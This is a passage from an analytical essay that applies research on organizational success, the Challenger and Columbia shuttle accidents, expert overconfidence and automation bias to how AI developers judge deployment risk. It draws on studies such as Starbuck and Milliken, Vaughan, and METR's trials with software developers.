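All of this is an inference from other industries, but a company could test it by checking its own records for how often operating staff objected to a deployment that researchers wanted, and how often the objection delayed or stopped it. OpenAI's decision to restrict work on its Astra models in August 2026 is some evidence against the worst case, because it shows that a research-led company can put a safety concern ahead of its research, at least when the warning signs are strong.

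The neglect of dissent also matters for accidents, because preventing them depends on hearing bad news early. In the phone company experiment, success affected whom people consulted more than how much information they bought. An AI developer could similarly run hundreds of tests on a model while rarely consulting anyone likely to oppose its plans. Counting the tests would not reveal this, so it would be more informative to ask who designed them and whether any of those people had argued against the deployment.

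Narrow measures of success are a problem for safety even if Miller is wrong about what causes them, because an agent's success rate doesn't measure how much harm its failures could do. Audia and colleagues suggest that successful companies should set goals in areas where they are doing less well. Their example is Boeing, which had the largest share of the aircraft market. Its executives began to track the proportion of new planes in airlines' fleets, because airlines that kept their old planes, including old Boeings, were not buying new ones. This drew attention to the high prices that were deterring customers. An AI developer could likewise track how long it takes to revoke an agent's access, or what share of deliberately planted faults its reviewers catch.

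The findings on persistence are harder to apply. Persistence is dangerous when a company keeps using an outdated test, but a company that keeps its strict review through several new models might be safer. Margin trimming also seems to contradict these findings, because it involves changing too much after success, not too little. The two are compatible if successful companies protect whatever they credit for their success and cut the rest. A research-led developer might then keep its training methods for years but drop a review step after a few quiet months. Audia and colleagues did not test this in either study, because they measured how much companies changed their strategies, not what happened to their safeguards.

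## Starbuck's studies of failure and the space shuttle accidents

William Starbuck studied how success affects safeguards. His best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the shuttle program's 24 successful flights. He studied it after years of research on companies that had nearly collapsed.

### Why successful organizations dismiss warnings

In the 1970s Starbuck, Paul Nystrom and Bo Hedberg studied organizations facing crises. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) uses these cases to explain how success can lead to failure. Organizations repeat what worked by following "programs", which are much like Levitt and March's routines. The programs also determine what information people collect, so managers may keep getting good reports after customers or technology have changed.

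Starbuck's main example is Facit, a Swedish maker of office equipment. Its managers saw mechanical calculators as the core of the business and built factories that made better ones at lower cost than any other company's in the world. Sales and profits more than doubled between 1962 and 1970. Some of Facit's engineers knew that electronics would change the industry, and a subsidiary had designed electronic calculators, but top managers refused to produce them. They relied on information about their existing customers, who liked mechanical calculators, and had no way of hearing from people who were already buying electronic ones. When demand collapsed, the managers closed typewriter and furniture factories to protect the calculator factories. After a larger firm bought Facit, its new managers discovered that customers wanted at least three times as many typewriters as Facit could make.

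Starbuck and Nystrom (2006, first published in 1984) argue in *To avoid organizational crises, unlearn* that top managers who remember past successes tend to explain early signs of trouble as temporary. Before managers can learn anything new, they have to "unlearn", which means discovering that they should no longer rely on their current beliefs and methods.

Technical experts may find unlearning especially hard. Starbuck (1996) gives several reasons in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*. Experts would lose income and status if their specialty became a dead end. Expertise also trains people to notice some things and overlook others, including events just outside their field. Starbuck supports these claims with earlier research and case histories, but does not measure whether experts resist evidence more than other people do.

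In one case history, the Swedish navy spent years hunting Soviet submarines with depth charges and never caught one in a hunt. In 1987 a seal expert suggested that the navy was chasing young seals at play. Officials replied that there had been many reliable sightings, and the search went on for another ten days. New underwater microphones later showed that minks sound much like submarines. In 1995 the defense chief conceded that supposed intruders had probably been minks, but maintained that there had been five real foreign operations since 1981. The navy had hardly any successes to make it complacent, but its leaders blamed each failed hunt on the enemy's skill. The case shows that organizations can explain away failures as well as warnings.

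Managers can also be wrong about basic facts. Mezias and Starbuck (2003) conclude in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* that these perceptions are often very inaccurate. Starbuck's slide *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions* gives results for a group of executive MBA students. About 35% were within 11% of the right answer, another 35% gave figures at least 75% too low, and 24% gave figures between 3 and 49 times too high. People with more job experience did no better. At one very large firm, between 40% and 80% of those asked said they didn't know.

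Starbuck and Mezias (1996) had earlier warned in *Opening Pandora's box* that such errors may come from the research methods and not from the managers. A manager can also look up a figure before deciding. The results are therefore only a reason to check what managers believe, for instance by comparing an AI executive's estimate of how many agents can change production code with the actual list of permissions.

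### What 24 successful flights could show

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* below 53°F. Columbia Magazine describes how the company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled the engineers. The temperature was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

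In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) asked what people at NASA could have inferred from the earlier flights. They set out three rival theories of how one success affects the chance of another. Each can be right, depending on the circumstances.

| Effect of a success on the next attempt | Reasoning | When it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The system has a fixed reliability | The failure rate is constant and already known |
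| Another success becomes more likely | Success demonstrates that the equipment and the people are good | The failure rate is constant but unknown, so each success is evidence that it is low |
| Another success becomes less likely | People grow complacent after success and more careful after failure | People respond to success by cutting safeguards |

Suppose the failure rate was constant but unknown. Someone with no idea what it was might begin by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of failure after a run of successes is then:

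chance that the next flight fails = 1 / (number of successes + 2)

After 24 successes, this gives a failure risk of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The successes had lowered the estimate from 1 in 2 before the first flight, but the remaining risk was substantial.

Another approach is to ask how high the failure rate could have been without making the record surprising. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which 24 successes in a row would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

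(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record was therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 12%, or one flight in eight or nine. NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

The figure of 1 in 26 depends heavily on the uniform prior, which is too pessimistic for a vehicle that engineers had tested for years. Someone who had seen one failure in 50 comparable flights would have lowered their estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 74 after the 24 successes. Those successes could only adjust an estimate that had to be based mostly on other evidence.

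### How far the estimates differed

The physicist Richard Feynman discussed NASA's estimates of shuttle risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

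The flight record could hardly have settled this disagreement, because both estimates made a perfect record likely. NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and a 99.98% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers believed. The accident was far more informative, because a loss on the 25th flight was almost 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

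Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail on a mission.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' history. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 500 missions of 500 seconds each. That made the risk from undiscovered faults about 1 in 500 for each engine on each mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not yet fixed.

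These estimates give mixed support to the idea that building expertise produces overconfidence. The engine's makers were much more optimistic than the Marshall engineers or the outside consultant, as the idea would predict. But they also had a commercial interest in the engine, and managers, who were further from the hardware, were the most confident of all. Feynman gathered the figures from a few interviews, some of them informal. Later flights did not show who was right about the engines. NASA never lost a shuttle to an engine failure, but even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, there would have been a 26% chance of flying 135 times without such a loss. Engineers also kept improving the engines.

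### How success leads people to trim margins

All these calculations assume the failure rate stays the same. Starbuck and Milliken argued that success changes it. Engineers add margins to a design because they know they haven't thought of everything. Managers are responsible for costs and schedules, and after a run of successes they start to see an unused margin as waste. They ask for a slightly smaller one, the next attempt also succeeds, and the smaller margin becomes the new standard. Starbuck and Milliken called this "fine-tuning" and concluded that it continues until a serious failure occurs. It is called margin trimming here because "fine-tuning" also means the further training of an AI model.

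The process can be gradual enough to produce a long record without failures. Suppose the first flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and after each success the organization trims safety margins enough to raise the next flight's risk by a fifth.

| Flight | Chance that it fails | Chance that all earlier flights succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% | n/a |
| 9th | 0.4% | 98% |
| 17th | 1.8% | 92% |
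| 25th | 7.9% | 67% |

In this example, an organization has a two in three chance of reaching its 25th flight with a perfect record, and its staff would have grown more confident along the way, even though the risk by then is almost 80 times what it was at the start. The formula based on a constant failure rate would give a risk of 3.8%, less than half the true figure.

The numbers are invented, but Feynman found a similar sequence in NASA's rules for the blades in one of the engine's fuel pumps. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run for twice the permitted time without a failure. Engineers kept having to replace major parts, so NASA began to apply the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in the blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. By the logic of the original rule, NASA would have set the limit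 well below that, but it set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Finally, some people argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Feynman accepted that the last argument might be correct, since engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken off. *Challenger*'s engines also worked perfectly on its final flight. Reducing a safety margin does not always cause an accident, and sometimes the margin is unnecessary. Feynman was worried because each change made the rule easier to meet without improving anyone's understanding of how the cracks grew.

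NASA treated the O-rings in much the same way. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials said that there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. That bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Officials also relied on a formula for predicting erosion, but engineers had made it by fitting a curve to scattered data, and some actual results were twice what the curve predicted.

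### Did managers overrule the experts, or did the experts agree?

Starbuck and Milliken saw the different responsibilities of engineers and managers as central to the Challenger accident. The night before the launch, a senior Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He did, and the company withdrew its objection to launching.

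The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the term "normalization of deviance". The term describes how people gradually come to accept departures from the original design or rules as normal. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, engineers followed every prescribed procedure as they found and fixed problems with the O-rings, then found and fixed new ones, until accepting such problems had become routine.

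Vaughan, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that both engineers and managers at NASA believed it was safe to fly, because they had analyzed the damage and later flights had succeeded. She rejects the idea that anyone there knowingly gambled. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) adds that NASA deliberately put engineers from different specialties together so that they would disagree, and required consensus before a launch. But Congress had funded the shuttle on the promise that it would largely pay for itself, which depended on frequent flights, so NASA would not delay a launch unless the data clearly showed a serious threat.

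The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers cut safety margins against the engineers' judgment, giving engineers the power to stop a launch should help. It would help much less if the engineers themselves had come to see the damage as acceptable. In that case, someone who had not watched the damage become normal would have to review the decision.

There is evidence for both Starbuck and Milliken's account and Vaughan's. Feynman reported a wide gap between engineers' and managers' risk estimates, and engineers objected to the final launch, which fits Starbuck and Milliken's account. But engineers had approved earlier flights despite eroded seals, which fits Vaughan's. Her account is also closer to the concern about AI developers, because it explains how competent technical staff can persuade themselves to accept a hazard. In Starbuck and Milliken's account, the accident might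 have been avoided if managers had deferred to the experts.

The engineers also presented their case badly. To argue that cold was dangerous, they showed the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals. Some of the damage had occurred in warm weather, so the pattern looked weak. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since the commission chose the dividing line after the accident, but the engineers already had the data they needed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by studying the tasks on which an agent misbehaved without comparing them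 with the tasks that went well.

Starbuck recommends assuming at first that every warning is at least partly valid, then looking for evidence of its accuracy outside the message itself. At Thiokol, this might have meant asking how often these engineers had previously opposed a launch. It would also have shifted the burden of proof, which was on the engineers to show that the launch was dangerous. A safety review usually requires someone to show that a launch is safe.

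### Columbia and the return of old habits

NASA completed 87 successful flights after *Challenger*, then lost *Columbia* in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

Foam loss, like O-ring erosion, had a long history. The original design did not allow for it, but foam had come off on many flights without causing a disaster. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters during the launch of *Atlantis*, and NASA kept flying. A few days after the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan points out that someone in the same job could have said this about O-ring erosion before 1986.

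Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun edited a book about the accident, *Organization at the Limit* (2005). In his own chapter, Farjoun describes a "safety drift" in the years before the accident and examines why NASA failed to correct it. An independent team that reviewed the shuttle program had warned NASA in 2000 against accepting risks merely because earlier flights had succeeded.

*Columbia* also supports Starbuck and Milliken's emphasis on managers. During the mission, engineers worried about the foam asked for images of the damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. However, the engineers who estimated the damage used a model designed for much smaller debris. They had too little relevant expertise, which is a different problem from trusting expertise too much.

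Two accidents at one agency cannot show how often safety drift occurs elsewhere. A later study, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, examined whether pharmaceutical companies go through a similar cycle. According to UT News' *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), a serious error makes a company focus on safety at the expense of efficiency and innovation. That focus then fades, other priorities return, and the company makes new errors. This suggests that even a strong reaction to an accident may be temporary.

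### Near misses and learning from failure

Case studies leave it unclear whether near misses themselves make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that the flaw ruined it, and a third that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much more highly than after the failure, although the manager had made the same decisions in each case.

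In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on with a severe sandstorm forecast. They knew driving through the storm carried a 40% chance of destroying the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

Past survival could be a reason to doubt the 40% figure, but a few lucky escapes should not change anyone's estimate much, because a rover would survive three storms in a row 22% of the time even if the figure were correct. Participants in both groups also said the risk was 40%, so the near misses made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. If staff at AI developers react similarly, asking them to estimate an agent's failure rate would not reveal the problem. Developers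 would also need to check whether staff were accepting higher risks than before.

The rover experiment isolates the effect of near misses better than the shuttle cases do, because the two groups differed only in what they learned about earlier storms. But participants had very little to lose if the simulated rover was lost, and they worked alone, without the reviews and arguments that precede a real launch.

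In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the history of the orbital launch industry to separate the effects of past successes from those of past failures. They found that organizations can learn more from their failures than from their successes, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports, and that knowledge gained from failure lasted longer. This helps to explain how experience can improve performance in general while a long run of successes teaches an organization little.

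Madsen and Desai's findings do not justify allowing more failures. A launch failure is obvious, and engineers usually have plenty of data for finding its cause, but an AI agent's failure may leave no visible damage, and then nobody will investigate it. Failure can also teach the wrong lesson. Starbuck's slide *Success and failure in behavioral learning* cites research by Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner in which firms imitated behavior that had led to success but did not avoid behavior that had led to failure. That research was about learning from other firms, so it does not contradict Madsen and Desai, but it suggests that one AI developer's accident might not make its rivals more careful.

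### When deferring to experts makes organizations safer

Some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study several of these "high-reliability organizations", including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described their common habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in these organizations look constantly for small signs of failure and distrust simple explanations. They also practice "deference to expertise": when something unusual happens, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

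High-reliability researchers use "expertise" to mean operating expertise, in the terms used for AI developers. The sailor's expertise comes from watching the deck, and the sailor may know very little about aircraft design. The researchers' findings seem to conflict with Starbuck's warning that experts resist unwelcome evidence, but they do not support deferring to people merely because they built a system.

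Starbuck also trusted people who were close to the work. Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck (1976) recommended in *Camping on Seesaws* that the people who do an organization's work take primary responsibility for learning and inventing new methods. They were more skeptical of designers who plan from a distance, because designers' forecasts are unreliable.

Vaughan describes how NASA's Apollo program relied on the judgment of engineers who worked closely with the technology. For the shuttle, NASA hired contractors to make many of the parts and moved many of its own engineers to desk jobs coordinating the contractors and keeping records. By this account, NASA weakened its hands-on expertise before *Challenger*. This is a competing explanation for the accident, and if it is right, the remedy would be more hands-on expertise.

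Thiokol's engineers complicate the distinction because they had both kinds of knowledge. They had helped to build the boosters, and they also studied the seals that came back after each flight. They probably worried about the cold because they had studied the seals. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whose judgment to trust. A better guide is whether the person regularly sees how the system behaves in use and what happens when it goes wrong.

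Research on high-reliability organizations has a selection problem like the one in Miller's work on corporate decline, but it starts with organizations that have good records instead of bad ones. Other organizations may have had the same habits and still suffered serious accidents. Vaughan's comparison of NASA with air traffic control is more informative because it includes an organization that suffered catastrophes and one that mostly avoided them. Both were short of government money and under pressure to keep to a schedule. However, the shuttle was experimental, while controllers direct standardized aircraft, which might explain much of the difference in their safety records.

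It also limits how far an AI developer could copy air traffic control. Its closest equivalents to controllers are probably the people who read agents' transcripts, respond when something goes wrong and revoke permissions. Giving them authority to stop a deployment would follow the principle of deference to expertise. But a controller handles the same types of aircraft for years, while staff who supervise agents may get only a few months with a model before another replaces it. A developer could therefore defer to the right people before they had seen enough of the new model to know what to look for.

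## Experiments on experts' confidence and their trust in automation

Deferring to experts is safer when they know how far to trust their own judgment. Accident investigators can seldom measure this because they rarely have a record of how confident each person was before the accident. In an experiment, researchers can ask experts and novices the same questions, record each person's estimates and confidence, and check both against the right answers.

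### Experts are more precise but miss about as often

Researchers often measure confidence by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. If people were well calibrated, 90% of their ranges would contain it, but in most studies only 30% to 60% do.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether experts do better. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This made other differences between the groups, such as age, less likely to be mistaken for effects of expertise.

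When the answers were percentages, experts' ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts did know more, and the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth. But they also gave narrower ranges, and the two effects roughly canceled out. A range contains the right answer only if:

distance from the middle of the range to the right answer ≤ half the width of the range

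If someone learns enough to halve the distance between their estimate and the true value, but also halves the width of their range, the true value will fall outside the range as often as before. If the experts' errors followed a bell curve, their ranges would have had to be almost three times as wide to contain the true value 90% of the time. An equally overconfident engineer who was 90% sure that an agent fails at 4% to 6% of its tasks should have given a range of about 2% to 8%.

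Experts did somewhat better than novices when the answers were quantities, with 43% of their ranges containing the right answer compared with 36% for novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for the IT figures, which averaged over 27 billion.

McKenzie and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of experts' ranges. The table puts some of those results next to their own.

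| Experts | Stated confidence | Share of ranges that were right | Novices in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals | 90–95% | 40–60% | None |
| Exchange-rate forecasters | 90% | 40–56% | About the same |
| Auditors | 98% | 93% | None |
| Students and IT professionals, percentage questions | 90% | 44% | 41% |

The auditors were almost well calibrated, but the experimenters had trained them in expressing uncertainty and let them revise their answers, so their auditing expertise may not be the reason.

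These results count against the middle version of the claim, that expertise raises confidence faster than it improves judgment, at least as a general rule. The experts in San Diego showed more confidence than the novices by giving narrower ranges, but their accuracy had improved by about as much. One exception is a study of stock price forecasts, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, in which graduate finance students were more overconfident than undergraduates.

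Other people's expectations of experts may be the larger problem. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' ranges to be right 75% of the time and novices' 48%, overrating experts by 31 percentage points and novices by 7. A manager at an AI developer who made the same mistake would rely too heavily on a researcher's narrow estimate of an agent's failure rate, even if the researcher was no more overconfident than anyone else.

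The participants in San Diego knew their subjects, but few of them made this kind of estimate for a living. People who do might be better at it, depending on how quickly they find out that they were wrong.

### Why weather forecasters are better calibrated

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence. It cites research by Murphy and Winkler on weather forecasters and by Keren on bridge players. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After 100 such forecasts, a forecaster who counts 50 wet days can tell that 30% was too low.

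Weather forecasters also find out whether they were right, whatever they predicted. But someone who approves AI deployments never learns whether a deployment they blocked would have caused harm, and they learn little from one they approved if nothing visibly goes wrong.

Most experts get slower and less clear feedback than forecasters do. McKenzie and colleagues point out that anyone can immediately see how narrow an expert's estimated range is, but it may take years to learn whether the range contained the true value, and it takes many ranges to tell whether the expert is well calibrated. Experts may therefore learn to sound precise. In a deployment meeting, an engineer who puts the failure rate between 1% and 20% will probably seem less knowledgeable than one who says 4% to 6%.

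An AI developer could give its staff feedback on their predictions of ordinary failures, much like the feedback forecasters get. Engineers could write down how likely each of an agent's code changes is to pass its tests, then check the results the next morning. But this would do little to improve their calibration about rare, severe failures.

### When people feel like experts

Without good feedback, people may judge what they know by how expert they feel. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) by asking people about things that do not exist. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more likely they were to say they knew invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The pattern was specific to each subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology.

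A further experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. According to the summary in Bownds's *Overclaiming* (2015), the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to say they recognized places that did not exist. An AI developer's staff might likewise feel that they understand a new model because it passed easy tests.

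The main finding of this research is that people who feel like experts overclaim more, whatever their actual knowledge. The research does not show that people who know more overclaim more. Researchers at a frontier developer probably know a great deal about AI and feel that they do, and the experiments suggest that the feeling is the reason for concern.

Feeling like an expert may also make people less willing to consider other views. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) call this "earned dogmatism" in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*. They argue that social norms entitle experts to be more closed-minded, and report six experiments in support. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one in which participants were more likely to accept a man's approach to politics if the text they read presented him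 as an expert.

The evidence for earned dogmatism is weak. Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments and reported in 2018 that the effect occurs with only some ways of making people feel like experts. Ottati's co-authors, posting as OPEN-MINDED_EXPERTS in a *Science AMA Series* discussion, said they had not measured whether people actually seek out other information. The phone company experiment by Audia and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it recorded whose advice people paid for. *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (Ottati, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports that research on people with real political knowledge, rather than just a feeling of expertise, has produced mixed results.

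### Doctors who received wrong advice from a model

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write that people who overestimate their own abilities may ignore a system that is right. In the research they review, how much people rely on a system depends on how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose.

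A doctor's professional confidence should therefore give some protection against a diagnostic tool's mistakes. A researcher who helped train an agent is in a different position, because trusting the agent partly means trusting their own work. This is an inference, as none of the experiments below tested people on a system they had built.

Researchers have tested whether training helps people resist automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to check it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

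Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. Three other doctors then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
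|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers registered the trial seven weeks before it began, according to Akhtar's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). This limited their freedom to change what they were looking for once they had results.

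The trial is good evidence that some training in evaluating a model's output is not enough to stop its errors from misleading skilled people. It did not include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether or how the course affected the bias. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't rule out that doctors who received the flawed advice still did better than they would have alone.

Following wrong advice also does not prove that someone trusts a system too much. If a model is nearly always right, a sensible user will sometimes accept its mistakes. The doctors could not have known that the researchers had deliberately introduced errors into half the cases. To detect overtrust, a trial would have to vary how often the model was wrong and observe whether people adjusted how much they checked.

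Studies of whether teaching helps students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short course did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

### Technical knowledge of AI and overestimation

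*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people who know more about AI are better at judging their own work with it. In the study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each question. Afterward, they estimated how many they had got right and filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI.

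A second study with 452 people repeated the task and added a group without AI. Participants could also earn extra pay for accurate estimates, in case people in the first study had not tried hard to assess themselves.

| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

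AI use was associated with higher scores, but people overestimated themselves about as much without it. The second study therefore gives little reason to think that AI caused the overestimation.

The finding most relevant to AI developers is that people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). They were also slightly more confident in their individual answers, but scored no better than other people. The middle version of the claim predicts this pattern.

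However, the effect is small. In the first study, people with one standard deviation more technical understanding (a typical difference between two people) overestimated by about 0.8 of a question more on average. Technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

The questionnaire also relied on people to describe their own knowledge. People who tend to think well of themselves might claim both a better understanding of AI and a higher score, which would produce the correlation even if real knowledge had no effect. Atir and colleagues found this kind of link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their questionnaire was designed for non-experts, so scoring high on technical understanding does not make someone comparable to an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic.

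The questionnaire separately measured how well people thought they could use AI in practice, and this barely correlated with overestimation (0.05 and 0.09). By analogy, this gives only weak support to the idea that overconfidence comes from expertise in building systems rather than operating them, because the difference between the correlations is small and people who scored high on one scale usually scored high on the other.

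### METR's trials with software developers

The researchers chose the problems in these experiments. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers instead listed tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In the trial reported in METR's 2025 paper, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. On these averages, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the programmer thought afterwards that it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

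The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even at the favorable end of the interval, AI made the work 2% slower, whereas the programmers reported a 20% saving. Their mistake is understandable, because they saw how long each task took with AI or without it, but never both. They knew their projects well and had used AI on them repeatedly, but that experience didn't let them make the comparison.

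METR also asked outside experts to forecast the result. Economists predicted that AI would reduce task time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The machine-learning experts, whose knowledge is closest to expertise in building AI, did about as well as the economists and worse than the programmers. This fits the idea that knowing how AI systems work is different from knowing how they perform in use. But the programmers also knew their own projects, and the forecasts were about time saved, not harm.

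The slowdown found in the first trial no longer holds. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results, where a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
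| Returning, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

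METR thinks these problems probably led it to underestimate the benefit, and that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before. A programmer who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI saved a fifth of the time might have been right a year later without getting any better at judging the savings. METR still warns that programmers' own reports of large savings can be unreliable.

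The later trial also shows how confidence in a tool can make it harder to evaluate. The programmers who were surest that AI helped were the least willing to work without it, so METR got the least data on the people and tasks it most wanted to measure. An AI developer could have the same problem if its teams relied on an agent too heavily to stop using it for a comparison.

People may also misjudge how much they will delegate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easiest versions, which included sums like 27 + 56, the stated rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. The tasks were simple and little was at stake, but the result is a reason for a company to log how much work its staff give to agents instead of relying on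 the staff's own estimates.

### From experiments to deployment decisions

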